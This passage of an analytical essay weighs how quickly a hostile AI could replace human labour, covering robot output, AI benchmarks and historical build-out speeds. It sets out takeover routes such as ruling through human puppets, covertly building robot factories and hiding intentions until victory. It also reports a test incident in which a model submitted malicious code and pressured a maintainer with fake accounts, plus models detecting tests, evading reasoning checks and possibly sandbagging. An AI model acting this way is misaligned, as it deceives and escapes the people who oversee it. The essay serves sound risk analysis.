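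Output then rose sharply. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and forecasts over 50,000 for the full year. By the end of September the total had passed 38,000, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100 for the first half and forecasts about 60,000 for the year. Manufacturers' own targets are less reliable. In July AgiBot, the biggest producer, expected to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint's figures imply that it had shipped about 14,000 humanoids by the end of September.

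So production in 2026 is about five times Cotra's figure, which shortens the table's answers by a little over two years if output doubles yearly. But most of these robots don't do the kind of work an AI would need. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or collecting training data, while manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%. If only those last two uses count, 18% of 50,000 is 9,000, which is close to Cotra's figure. WAM's source, the research firm Smart Analytics Global, puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, presumably because it counts work such as shop and reception jobs as commercial. Counterpoint judged in the autumn that factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage, and carmakers are trying out the robots a few at a time.

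AgiBot's experience in one factory suggests that this could change quickly. Its first workstation took about four months to get running, but each copy took only one or two weeks.

Yearly doubling is in line with what market analysts expect. Starting from 50,000 robots in 2026, it would mean 800,000 in 2030. For that year, IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000, Smart Analytics Global 500,000, and Bank of America 1.2 million. Denain and Rivière think that if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. Yearly quadrupling would exceed even that range, with 12.8 million robots in 2030.

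The main bottleneck Denain and Rivière identify in making robots is the supply of reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's speed into force. The world makes about 3 million of one important type a year, and a humanoid uses six of them, so present supply would limit output to 500,000 robots a year. Suppliers could expand, but a robot with highly dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers or more. Building a factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West. Denain and Rivière assume that people manage all this, and they leave out robots that help build robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves.

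If robot output keeps doubling every year, wear causes only a short delay unless robots fail very quickly. If every robot lasted a year, the working stock would be the latest year's output, roughly half of all the robots ever built, so reaching 100 million working robots would take about one year longer than if none wore out. If each robot lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, keeping 100 million at work would take 5.2 billion new ones a year, and output would need another six or seven years of doubling to reach that rate.

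On numbers alone, then, Cotra's ten years is possible. If production doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, the world would have built 10 million humanoids by late 2033 and 100 million by the end of 2036. Lee's fifty years makes sense only if the robots stay too clumsy or fragile to replace people for a long time, and the 2026 figures are little evidence either way. They show the rapid rise in numbers that he said would count against his estimate, but they don't yet show reliability.

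### Ways round the limit

The arithmetic describes one route, in which robots replace the present workforce roughly one for one. An AI might find a cheaper way.

An AI's most obvious option is to keep using people. Lee agrees that AI could run a whole society through workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would not put up with it, but the AI might not have to force them. Power station staff already work for pay, and few know or care which customers use the electricity. An AI that had quietly gained control of the right companies would only have to keep paying them. AI Impacts is right that persuading the whole supply chain to serve a machine would be hard, but that matters only if the workers know they are serving one.

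Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks an AI could start again with very little. In his scenario, everyone has died and one AI as capable as a great scientist is running on a chip attached to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. It could scavenge more panels and chips from houses and abandoned data centres, and each set would run another copy. The robots could repair each other. Solar panels can last thirty years, and Byrnes expects chips to last for decades, rather than the five to seven years AI Impacts gives, if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust.

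That would leave the AI a long time to learn to make chips, and Byrnes thinks it could use much simpler methods than people do. Leading factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever built. An electron beam can draw even finer circuits with equipment that is far easier to make, but it is so slow that a company would need millions of machines in warehouses covering square kilometres. No business would pay for that, but an AI with no competitors might still do it.

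This is a serious challenge to the self-destruction argument. If Byrnes is right, the tens of millions of workers who support AI today reflect the complexity of the human economy, and AI could survive with far less labour. But his case requires an AI that can run on a handful of scavenged chips, whereas today's best systems run in large data centres. It also requires robots that can already scavenge and make repairs without help, and a power source other than the grid, which would fail almost at once. Nobody has tested any of this. An AI with long-term goals would still be taking a risk it could avoid by waiting, but it might survive.

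Alexei Turchin, a writer on existential risk, describes a third route in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. In this scenario, neither superintelligence nor nanotechnology is possible. An AI takes over one country through human puppets and secretly builds robots and chip factories there, underground. When it no longer needs people, it attacks the rest of the world. Turchin guesses that the building might take about a year and that the chip factories would be the hardest part.

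The guess looks much too short. Turchin also says the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy. Davidson and Hadshar think a robot economy might double every year, but even at that rate, a country with 1% of world output would need nearly seven years to reach that size. Turchin admits that hiding this growth could be difficult, and adds that the delay would give other AIs time to take over other countries. A smaller hidden base using Byrnes's simple methods is easier to imagine, but it would take longer to produce anything useful in a war.

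*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests building the machine economy in space, where people could not easily interfere with it and robots would not need air or food. It estimates that this would take several decades to a century, so the idea gives little support to arguments for sudden extinction.

Self-copying biological machines would be a far quicker route, if they worked. Cotra can imagine a superintelligence directing people and robots in laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines. Eventually these might copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and also do the AI's computing. The AI would then need no chip factories or mines. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it might take decades of work on a new kind of technology. Tracking the number of robots would give no warning of this route, because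 the AI would hardly need them.

### Why dependence does not prevent takeover

An AI that needs people has a reason not to kill them all, but it could still rule them. Human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. A dictator cannot grow all the food or run the railways alone, and would fall if enough farmers and railway workers stopped work on the same day. They seldom do, because each would be taking a risk without knowing whether the others would join. People under an AI government would have the same problem. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while they still relied on people for essential physical work.

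*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* includes a story in which two AI systems win a world war with the help of human allies and then govern the survivors, whose lives are pleasant and full of entertainment. The AI systems secretly build a fleet of robots and an economy that doesn't need people. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the power to investigate security matters. When the robots are ready, the AI systems break down living things, including humans, for materials and fuel. In this story, the time needed to replace the human supply chain delays the deaths, but humanity loses control long before then.

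A takeover could also shorten the delay. Forecasts of robot production assume that companies build what customers will buy. An AI that controlled governments could order millions of people to build robots, as states have directed whole industries in wartime. It would also have less need to hide the factories.

People would have some power over such an AI as long as it needed them, but that power could fade well before the need disappeared. Cotra points out that an AI that depends on a few hundred workers could easily bribe or threaten them, unlike one that depends on a million.

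## Tests of what today's AI can do

No superhuman AI exists to test yet, but researchers can measure how fast today's systems are improving at the work that might lead to one, and how well that skill carries over to tasks outside a computer. AI has improved so quickly at software work that researchers keep having to replace their tests. The evidence about laboratory work and robots is thinner and older, and it suggests slower progress.

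### Software, puzzles and freelance work

| Test | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so the researchers fit a curve to the results. If h is the time horizon, the chance that the agent completes a task which takes a person time t is

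1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person just under seven hours. The horizon describes how hard the work is. It does not mean that an agent works alone for 27 hours, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If that pace continued until November 2027, the best public models would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person nearly seven working weeks.

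Individual figures are much less certain than the general direction. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. At the present rate, that gap equals about thirteen months of progress. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The November update added much longer tasks because the old ones could no longer measure the best models reliably.

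ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can learn something new. It consists of small, unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the aim and make a plan. People can solve all of them. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on this setup, according to The Decoder, and a later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on an adapted setup that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on that setup in November.

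ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. Once the leading models understood how a game worked, they generally played about as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had expected AI to keep needing far more trial and error than people, even after it could win.

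One argument for slow change comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to learn slowly from experience in the world, as self-driving cars did. The AI Futures Project answers that later systems may need fewer examples, and GPT-6 Astra's performance in the games is some evidence for this. But the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and nobody gets hurt when the player loses. ARC Prize does not claim that the model has human-level general intelligence.

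*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary paid work. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, such as animations, product designs and architectural plans. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about eleven hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3% of projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each met it on about 21%. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, which is how many people in the physical economy get their instructions.

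### How much of this reaches real research

An intelligence explosion would depend on AI doing AI research, and much of that work has no answer that a computer can check. METR's November update therefore included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

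A likely reason is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding. It works best when a computer can immediately check whether the model has succeeded. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

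AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could manage at that level of success had more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have nearly quadrupled. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

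In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to attack forecasts based on METR's chart. He calculates that, if the required reliability is 80% instead of 50%, agents at OpenAI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google tasks of about nine. Extrapolations from benchmarks give tasks 33 to 41 times as long. METR had expected some gap, because its human testers lack the background an employee would have and so take longer. But people had estimated that effect at tenfold at most.

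If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about five doublings, or eighteen months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's figures grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had implied. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI has changed its method since its first report, so this could be an anomaly. If it isn't, agents may soon be able to attempt very long projects but still need someone to catch their mistakes.

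A more direct question is whether AI has already sped up AI research. Naam reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged that help from AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. OpenAI researchers said in a survey that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means the agents make a team about 1.7 times as fast.

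A doubling of speed is far less than the thirtyfold acceleration that some growth models allow, and people still choose most of the research directions. It is still a large effect for tools that were much less capable a year earlier.

### Breaking into computer networks

Taking control of computers can have physical effects because factories, power stations and hospitals run on them. The UK government's AI Security Institute has built simulated company networks to test whether AI models can take them over. In April 2026, a model took over its small, weakly defended network for the first time.

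The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took over its hardest network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened this network and had not deliberately left any way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and ten thousand attempts at that price would cost less than $2 million.

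The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than intended. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI nevertheless gives GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical".

These results make a rapid loss of control over ordinary computers more plausible. They provide much less evidence about systems with no internet connection, which according to Heidy Khlaaf include nuclear facilities. An intruder also cannot make a factory do things its machines were not built to do.

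### Laboratory biology

Thomas Larsen's scenario, in which a clever AI tricks somebody into making a virus, assumes that the person could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that tested part of this assumption. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on biology tasks in a real laboratory. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet.

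About 5% of the people with AI (four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it (five people). The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Both differences could be due to chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but it is evidence against a very large one. As Eric Xing would have predicted, written instructions evidently did not make most beginners competent.

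The trial used models from mid-2025, when the best ones had time horizons of about two to four hours by METR's measure. Today's models have far longer time horizons and may be better at working out from a description or a photograph why an experiment has failed, so the same trial might give a different result now. But beginners' manual skills have not improved since 2025, and a more capable AI would still have to teach people who had never done the work.

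Experts, by contrast, have used AI to design working viruses. In work published in August 2026, researchers at Stanford University used it to design complete genomes for viruses that infect and kill bacteria but not people. They made about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Until recently, many biologists would have thought it very hard for AI to write the whole genome of a working virus.

A success rate of about 5% was enough because the team could make hundreds of candidates and test which ones killed bacteria in a dish. Xing's point that a single misplaced part ruins the whole applies to each failure, but the failures did not stop the project. The method depends on quick, cheap testing, though. Researchers can learn within days whether a virus kills bacteria, but they cannot learn from a dish how a disease would spread through a human population. The AI also started from a small and very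 well-studied virus.

In both cases, people did all the laboratory work. The Stanford team supplied the equipment, the skill and the judgement about which results to trust, and the beginners in the trial carried out the procedures by hand. These experiments are therefore evidence about what AI can add to human labour, but not about how soon a laboratory could run without people.

### Robots doing unfamiliar jobs

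A machine that replaced those people would have to cope with objects and rooms it had never seen. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested this ability in π0, a general-purpose robot-control model made by the company Physical Intelligence. They gave a robot arm simple jobs, such as picking something up and putting it somewhere else. Over more than 300 trials, the arm got about 42% of the way through its task on average.

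Longer chores are harder for robots. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, a competition run from Stanford, teams had simulated robots attempt 50 household activities. The organisers provided 200 demonstrations of each activity, so none was new to the robots. The winning team scored only 26%, including partial credit for unfinished activities.

Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.5, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered, although it was slow and made frequent mistakes. After training in about 100 places, it did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. So varied training data can help a robot work in unfamiliar surroundings.

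All these figures are about a year old or older, and robots have probably improved since. The amount is hard to measure because laboratories use different robots, chores and scoring rules. The best comparison with software comes from driving. In 2025 METR applied its time-horizon method to other fields and estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's driving software was doubling about every twenty months. At that rate a tenfold increase takes five and a half years, compared with one year at the current rate on METR's software tasks.

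Driving is not the same as handling objects, and the two rates come from different years. Still, the difference is what the infrastructure side would expect, since a robot has to gather much of its experience in real time and can break things while doing so. The slow rate may not last, because a company can send an improved control model overnight to every robot it has sold. If robots improve as models did on ARC-AGI-3, they may look clumsy until shortly before they become useful. That would fit Ajeya Cotra's suspicion that humanoids are held back mainly by bad software, though better software would not address Timothy B. Lee's worry that they wear out.

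### The July 2026 incident

To be a threat, an AI would need some reason to act against people as well as the ability to do so. The most striking recent evidence comes from a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, with internet access on and the model's safeguards off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

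*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario to check whether the model had attacked because it treated the scenario as pretend. The model attacked no less often when researchers told it that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A model's stated opinions are therefore a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a task.

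The incident is much weaker evidence of a lasting wish to harm people or gain power. A model that will do almost anything to finish its current task would behave the same way and have no reason to continue once the task was over. Such a model could still be dangerous if somebody gave it a harmful enough task. But the strongest form of the sudden-extinction claim requires a system that pursues its own aims for months or years and hides them, and nothing in the July incident required such a system.

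Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether they had become better behaved or better at recognising a test.

### Future systems and active defenders

That ambiguity affects a growing number of results. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 tests of how well models behave and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or a temptation looks like a trap. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading checks on its written reasoning.

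This makes alarming results more informative than reassuring ones. A model can hide a skill, but it can hardly fake one if the testers check for cheating. Similarly, an attack during a test shows that the model will attack under some conditions, whereas good behaviour may show only that it noticed the researchers. Mowshowitz worries that a model might deliberately underperform on biology tests.

Testing a future system is harder still. METR can calculate a time horizon only because skilled people can finish most of its tasks, or at least estimate how long they would take. The scale has no obvious meaning for work that no human can do, which is the work that would make an AI superhuman. Researchers can extrapolate the trend, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped from under 1% to 62.7% in six months, so a low score may be a poor guide to how the next model will perform. Extrapolation also cannot show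 what goals a more capable system would have.

Very few of these tests include an opponent. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences METR itself has identified between its tasks and real ones. No task involves competing or cooperating with other agents, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin is right that these missing features matter most in a fight. But he goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing about the larger risks from the benchmark, because an AI that could not complete long tasks even without opposition would be a much smaller threat.

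An agent that makes a mistake in an ordinary software task can read the error message and try again, but an attacker's mistake may set off an alarm. The risk of detection grows with every step of a plan, just as it does with every year of secret building. An AI with thousands of copies could keep going after many failures against separate targets, but each failure would also give defenders evidence to study.

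## The record: how fast infrastructure and institutions change

History is the main evidence of how long people take to rebuild factories, power supplies and laws around a machine, since tests show only what the machine can do. The pace has varied widely. American factories took more than forty years to switch from steam to electricity, but in 2024 the AI company xAI built what was then the largest AI supercomputer in 122 days.

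### Electricity in the factory

Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in the United States in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. In 1889, the motors in American factories had a total capacity of just over 15,000 horsepower, about a quarter of 1% of the power that drove machinery, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports that the share was still under 5% in 1900, when 3% of homes had electric light. Motors supplied just over 50% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

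These figures measure horsepower, but for decades factories used their new horsepower badly. In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work required, use lighter, single-storey buildings, and alter one department without stopping the others. David and Wright find that manufacturers' output, relative to the labour and capital they used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

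The economist Paul David had already used the slow electrification of factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity, and people now apply the same history to AI. David and Wright attribute the delay largely to money, because replacing a steam-driven plant that still worked did not pay. Wiring a factory did not itself take forty-six years. The owners of a textile mill built in Columbia, South Carolina, in 1893 had no steam plant to replace and chose electricity from the start.

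Motor capacity also grew quickly, by about 21% a year from 1889 to 1929 on Devine's figures, but it started so low that the growth took decades to show in the totals. An AI that built new sites for its own use would not have to wait for old equipment to wear out, but it would still have to work out how to arrange the new equipment, which took human engineers a generation.

### Fuels, ships and telephones

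Vaclav Smil, an energy scholar at the University of Manitoba, starts timing a new fuel when it reaches 5% of the world's supply. In his 2014 Scientific American article, *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, he finds that coal reached 5% in about 1840 and 50% in 1900. Oil reached 5% in 1915 and 25% 40 years later. Natural gas reached 5% in about 1930 and 25% about 55 years later. He concludes that a new energy source needs two or three generations to capture a large share of the market.

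Smil again says the pace is slow because people do not abandon things that work. He valued the world's fossil fuel infrastructure at $20 trillion or more. China alone had added almost 300 gigawatts of coal power in a decade and expected to run the plants for at least thirty years. Smil warns that three past energy transitions are too few to predict how fast the next one will go.

The choice of 5% as a starting point matters more than it seems to. Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve, in which the share of users at time t is

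L ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − m))),

where L is the final share, m is the date when the technology reaches half of it, and b sets how steep the curve is. If everybody eventually adopts the technology, it takes about as long to go from 0.25% to 5% as from 5% to 50%. A technology at 5% still looks minor, but half of that wait is already over. Factory motors did not follow the curve exactly. They took about eleven years over the early stretch and nineteen over the later one, probably because printers and textile makers had the most to gain and went first.

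The widest survey of delays between invention and adoption is Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Comin and Hobijn estimated adoption dates from how use grew. Use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a country where it is still rising steeply probably started late. They excluded about a third of the estimates as implausible because these put adoption more than ten years before invention. The remaining estimates gave an average lag of 47 years and a median of 35. The published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives an average of 45.

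Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and found an average lag of 41 years. Lags have become much shorter, from an average of 119 years for steam and motor ships to 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But the shortest lags are for digital technologies, which can use what already exists. A 4G network, for instance, can share masts, phone companies and customers with the 3G network before it. By contrast, solar power took 56 years and electric cars took 37.

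Those last two figures depend partly on the starting date. Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell in 1954, when solar power was far too expensive for ordinary use, so the lag includes decades in which hardly anyone had a reason to buy it. The averages also combine countries that adopted a technology at very different times. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in about 1813 and Nigeria in 1959. A hostile AI might need only one country, so the date relevant to extinction is closer to 1813.

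### Treaties

Slow institutions mostly hurt the defenders. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, and governments took twelve years to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs.

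Talks on autonomous weapons have gone no faster. Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules, after discussing the weapons at the UN for 13 years. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Over those 13 years, AI went from struggling to label photographs to breaking into well-protected computer networks.

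Governments can move faster after a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and by August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, although they had been negotiating about tests since 1958. An AI that hid its intentions until it was sure of winning would give governments no such crisis to react to.

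### Warplanes, vaccines, solar panels and data centres

American factories built 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Output doubled about every nine months, faster than the yearly doubling that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate for an economy of robots.

Wartime production was much harder than the totals suggest. At Willow Run in Michigan, where Ford built B-24 bombers, workers eventually finished one every 63 minutes on average, according to The Henry Ford's *B-24 Bomber Wing Assembly, Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant, 1944*. But Ford had broken ground in April 1941, and the plant produced almost nothing for its first two years. Drawings existed for only about 80% of the aircraft, and some contradicted each other, because aircraft makers had relied on their foremen to remember much of the important detail, so Ford's staff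 redrew the whole bomber. By the time Ford was building B-24s in large numbers, the army wanted a larger bomber.

Most wartime aircraft took two or three years from the start of design to the fifth finished plane, and more than another year to reach the five hundredth. Design had begun on nearly all the types that America built in quantity by June 1940, eighteen months before Pearl Harbor.

Another reason aircraft production grew so fast is that it took workers, aluminium and machine tools from the rest of the economy. American manufacturing as a whole tripled between 1938 and 1943, doubling about every three years. So even in a total war, manufacturing grew about a quarter as fast as its most favoured industry. Machines that had to supply their own mines, power stations and chip factories would grow at closer to the slower rate, unless they could keep taking resources from the human economy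 as the aircraft makers did.

The first Covid vaccines took 11 months from the start of work to emergency authorisation. A typical vaccine takes ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed*, a 2021 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Science News' *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly without cutting corners* explains that developers cut out the waiting between steps and kept the safety tests. The GAO report describes how the American programme overlapped its trials and began manufacturing before it had the results. By October 2020 the government had committed more than $10 billion to six candidates. Scientists also had two decades of research on related coronaviruses to build on. Even so, manufacturers ran short of factory space, supplies and trained staff.

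This case is better evidence about the speed of defence than the speed of attack. Most of the 11 months went on testing whether the vaccines were safe and worked, and an attacker releasing a virus would not need to test its safety.

Solar power has grown faster than the history of energy seemed to allow. According to Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* (2016), Smil thought a new energy source could grow by at most about 9% a year over the long term. By 2016, solar had grown by an average of about 40% a year for half a century. Growth has slowed since, but figures from the energy research group Ember imply that it averaged about 26% a year between 2016 and 2024, enough to double output every three years. Smil also wrote in 2014 that pumping water uphill was the only good way to store electricity on a large scale. But California's battery capacity grew from about 770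 megawatts in 2019 to more than 15,700 in 2025, according to the state.

Both sides can use these figures. Factories can turn out identical panels and battery cells far faster than anyone can build dams or nuclear plants, and a machine economy might also favour things it could mass-produce. But solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use. Seventy years after the first silicon cell, solar's share of total energy was therefore still below the 5% at which Smil starts timing a transition.

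The fastest examples of heavy construction now come from AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch's range for gigawatt-scale sites as just over a year to about 3.6 years. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five sites of that size, each run by a different company, would open that year.

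xAI built Colossus, its first site in Memphis, in a record 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls one to two years more typical. xAI saved time by moving into a shuttered Electrolux factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. It also saved time by bringing in its own gas turbines, while other builders often have to wait for grid power. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that building the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months in most of the United States, but that the average wait for power is four years.

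The factories that make the chips take even longer to build. TSMC, the leading chipmaker, announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020. In 2023 it postponed the start of production because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines, and it began volume production at the end of 2024.

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 5% of world energy, about 1840 | 50%, 1900 | 60 years |
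| Electric motors in US factories | First use, 1883 | Nearly 80% of drive capacity, 1929 | 46 years |
| 31 technologies, average | Invention | Adoption in the average country | 41 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Hiroshima, 1945 | Open for signature, 1968 | 23 years |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Start of talks | Agreement to begin drafting, 2026 | 13 years |
| US warplanes | 921 a year, 1939 | 96,318 a year, 1944 | 5 years |
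| TSMC's first Arizona plant | Announcement, 2020 | Volume production, 2024 | About 4.5 years |
| Gigawatt-scale AI data centre | Start of construction | Operation | Just over 1 to 3.6 years |
| Covid vaccines | Start of work, 2020 | Emergency authorisation, 2020 | 11 months |
| Colossus | Start of work, 2024 | Completion, 2024 | 122 days |

### What made the fast cases fast

The fast build-outs were well funded. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. An AI would struggle to steal that much. Hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, the largest theft of its kind at the time. But an AI might not have to raise the money, because companies are already paying for data centres to run AI.

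Urgency mattered as much. Before the United States entered the war, President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year, and a hundred days later the government had ordered 343. Millions of people later changed jobs, went without goods and worked long hours because they knew there was a war on. An AI working in secret could not ask people for such sacrifices, but it might not need to if companies and governments were already racing each other, which is how the robot factories get built in *AI 2027*.

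All the quick projects relied on things that already existed. Warplane makers could use the world's largest car industry, although only about a tenth of Ford's tools suited aircraft engines. The B-24 had already flown when Ford's engineers first saw the drawings. An AI would have much of the same advantage, because it would inherit today's factories, ports and laboratories. But nobody has yet built a robot that can replace a power station technician, and wartime methods are much better at scaling up production of a working design than at developing one.

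Governments also relaxed the rules. Congress suspended limits on the profits of aircraft makers, and regulators authorised the vaccines under emergency powers. Environmental campaigners say xAI ran its turbines in Memphis without air pollution permits. Builders can also choose places with fewer rules, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that companies are planning gigawatt sites in states like Texas partly for this reason. An AI that did not care about the law could ignore permits, but a large site without them attracts inspectors, and officials cannot waive rules for a project they do not know about.

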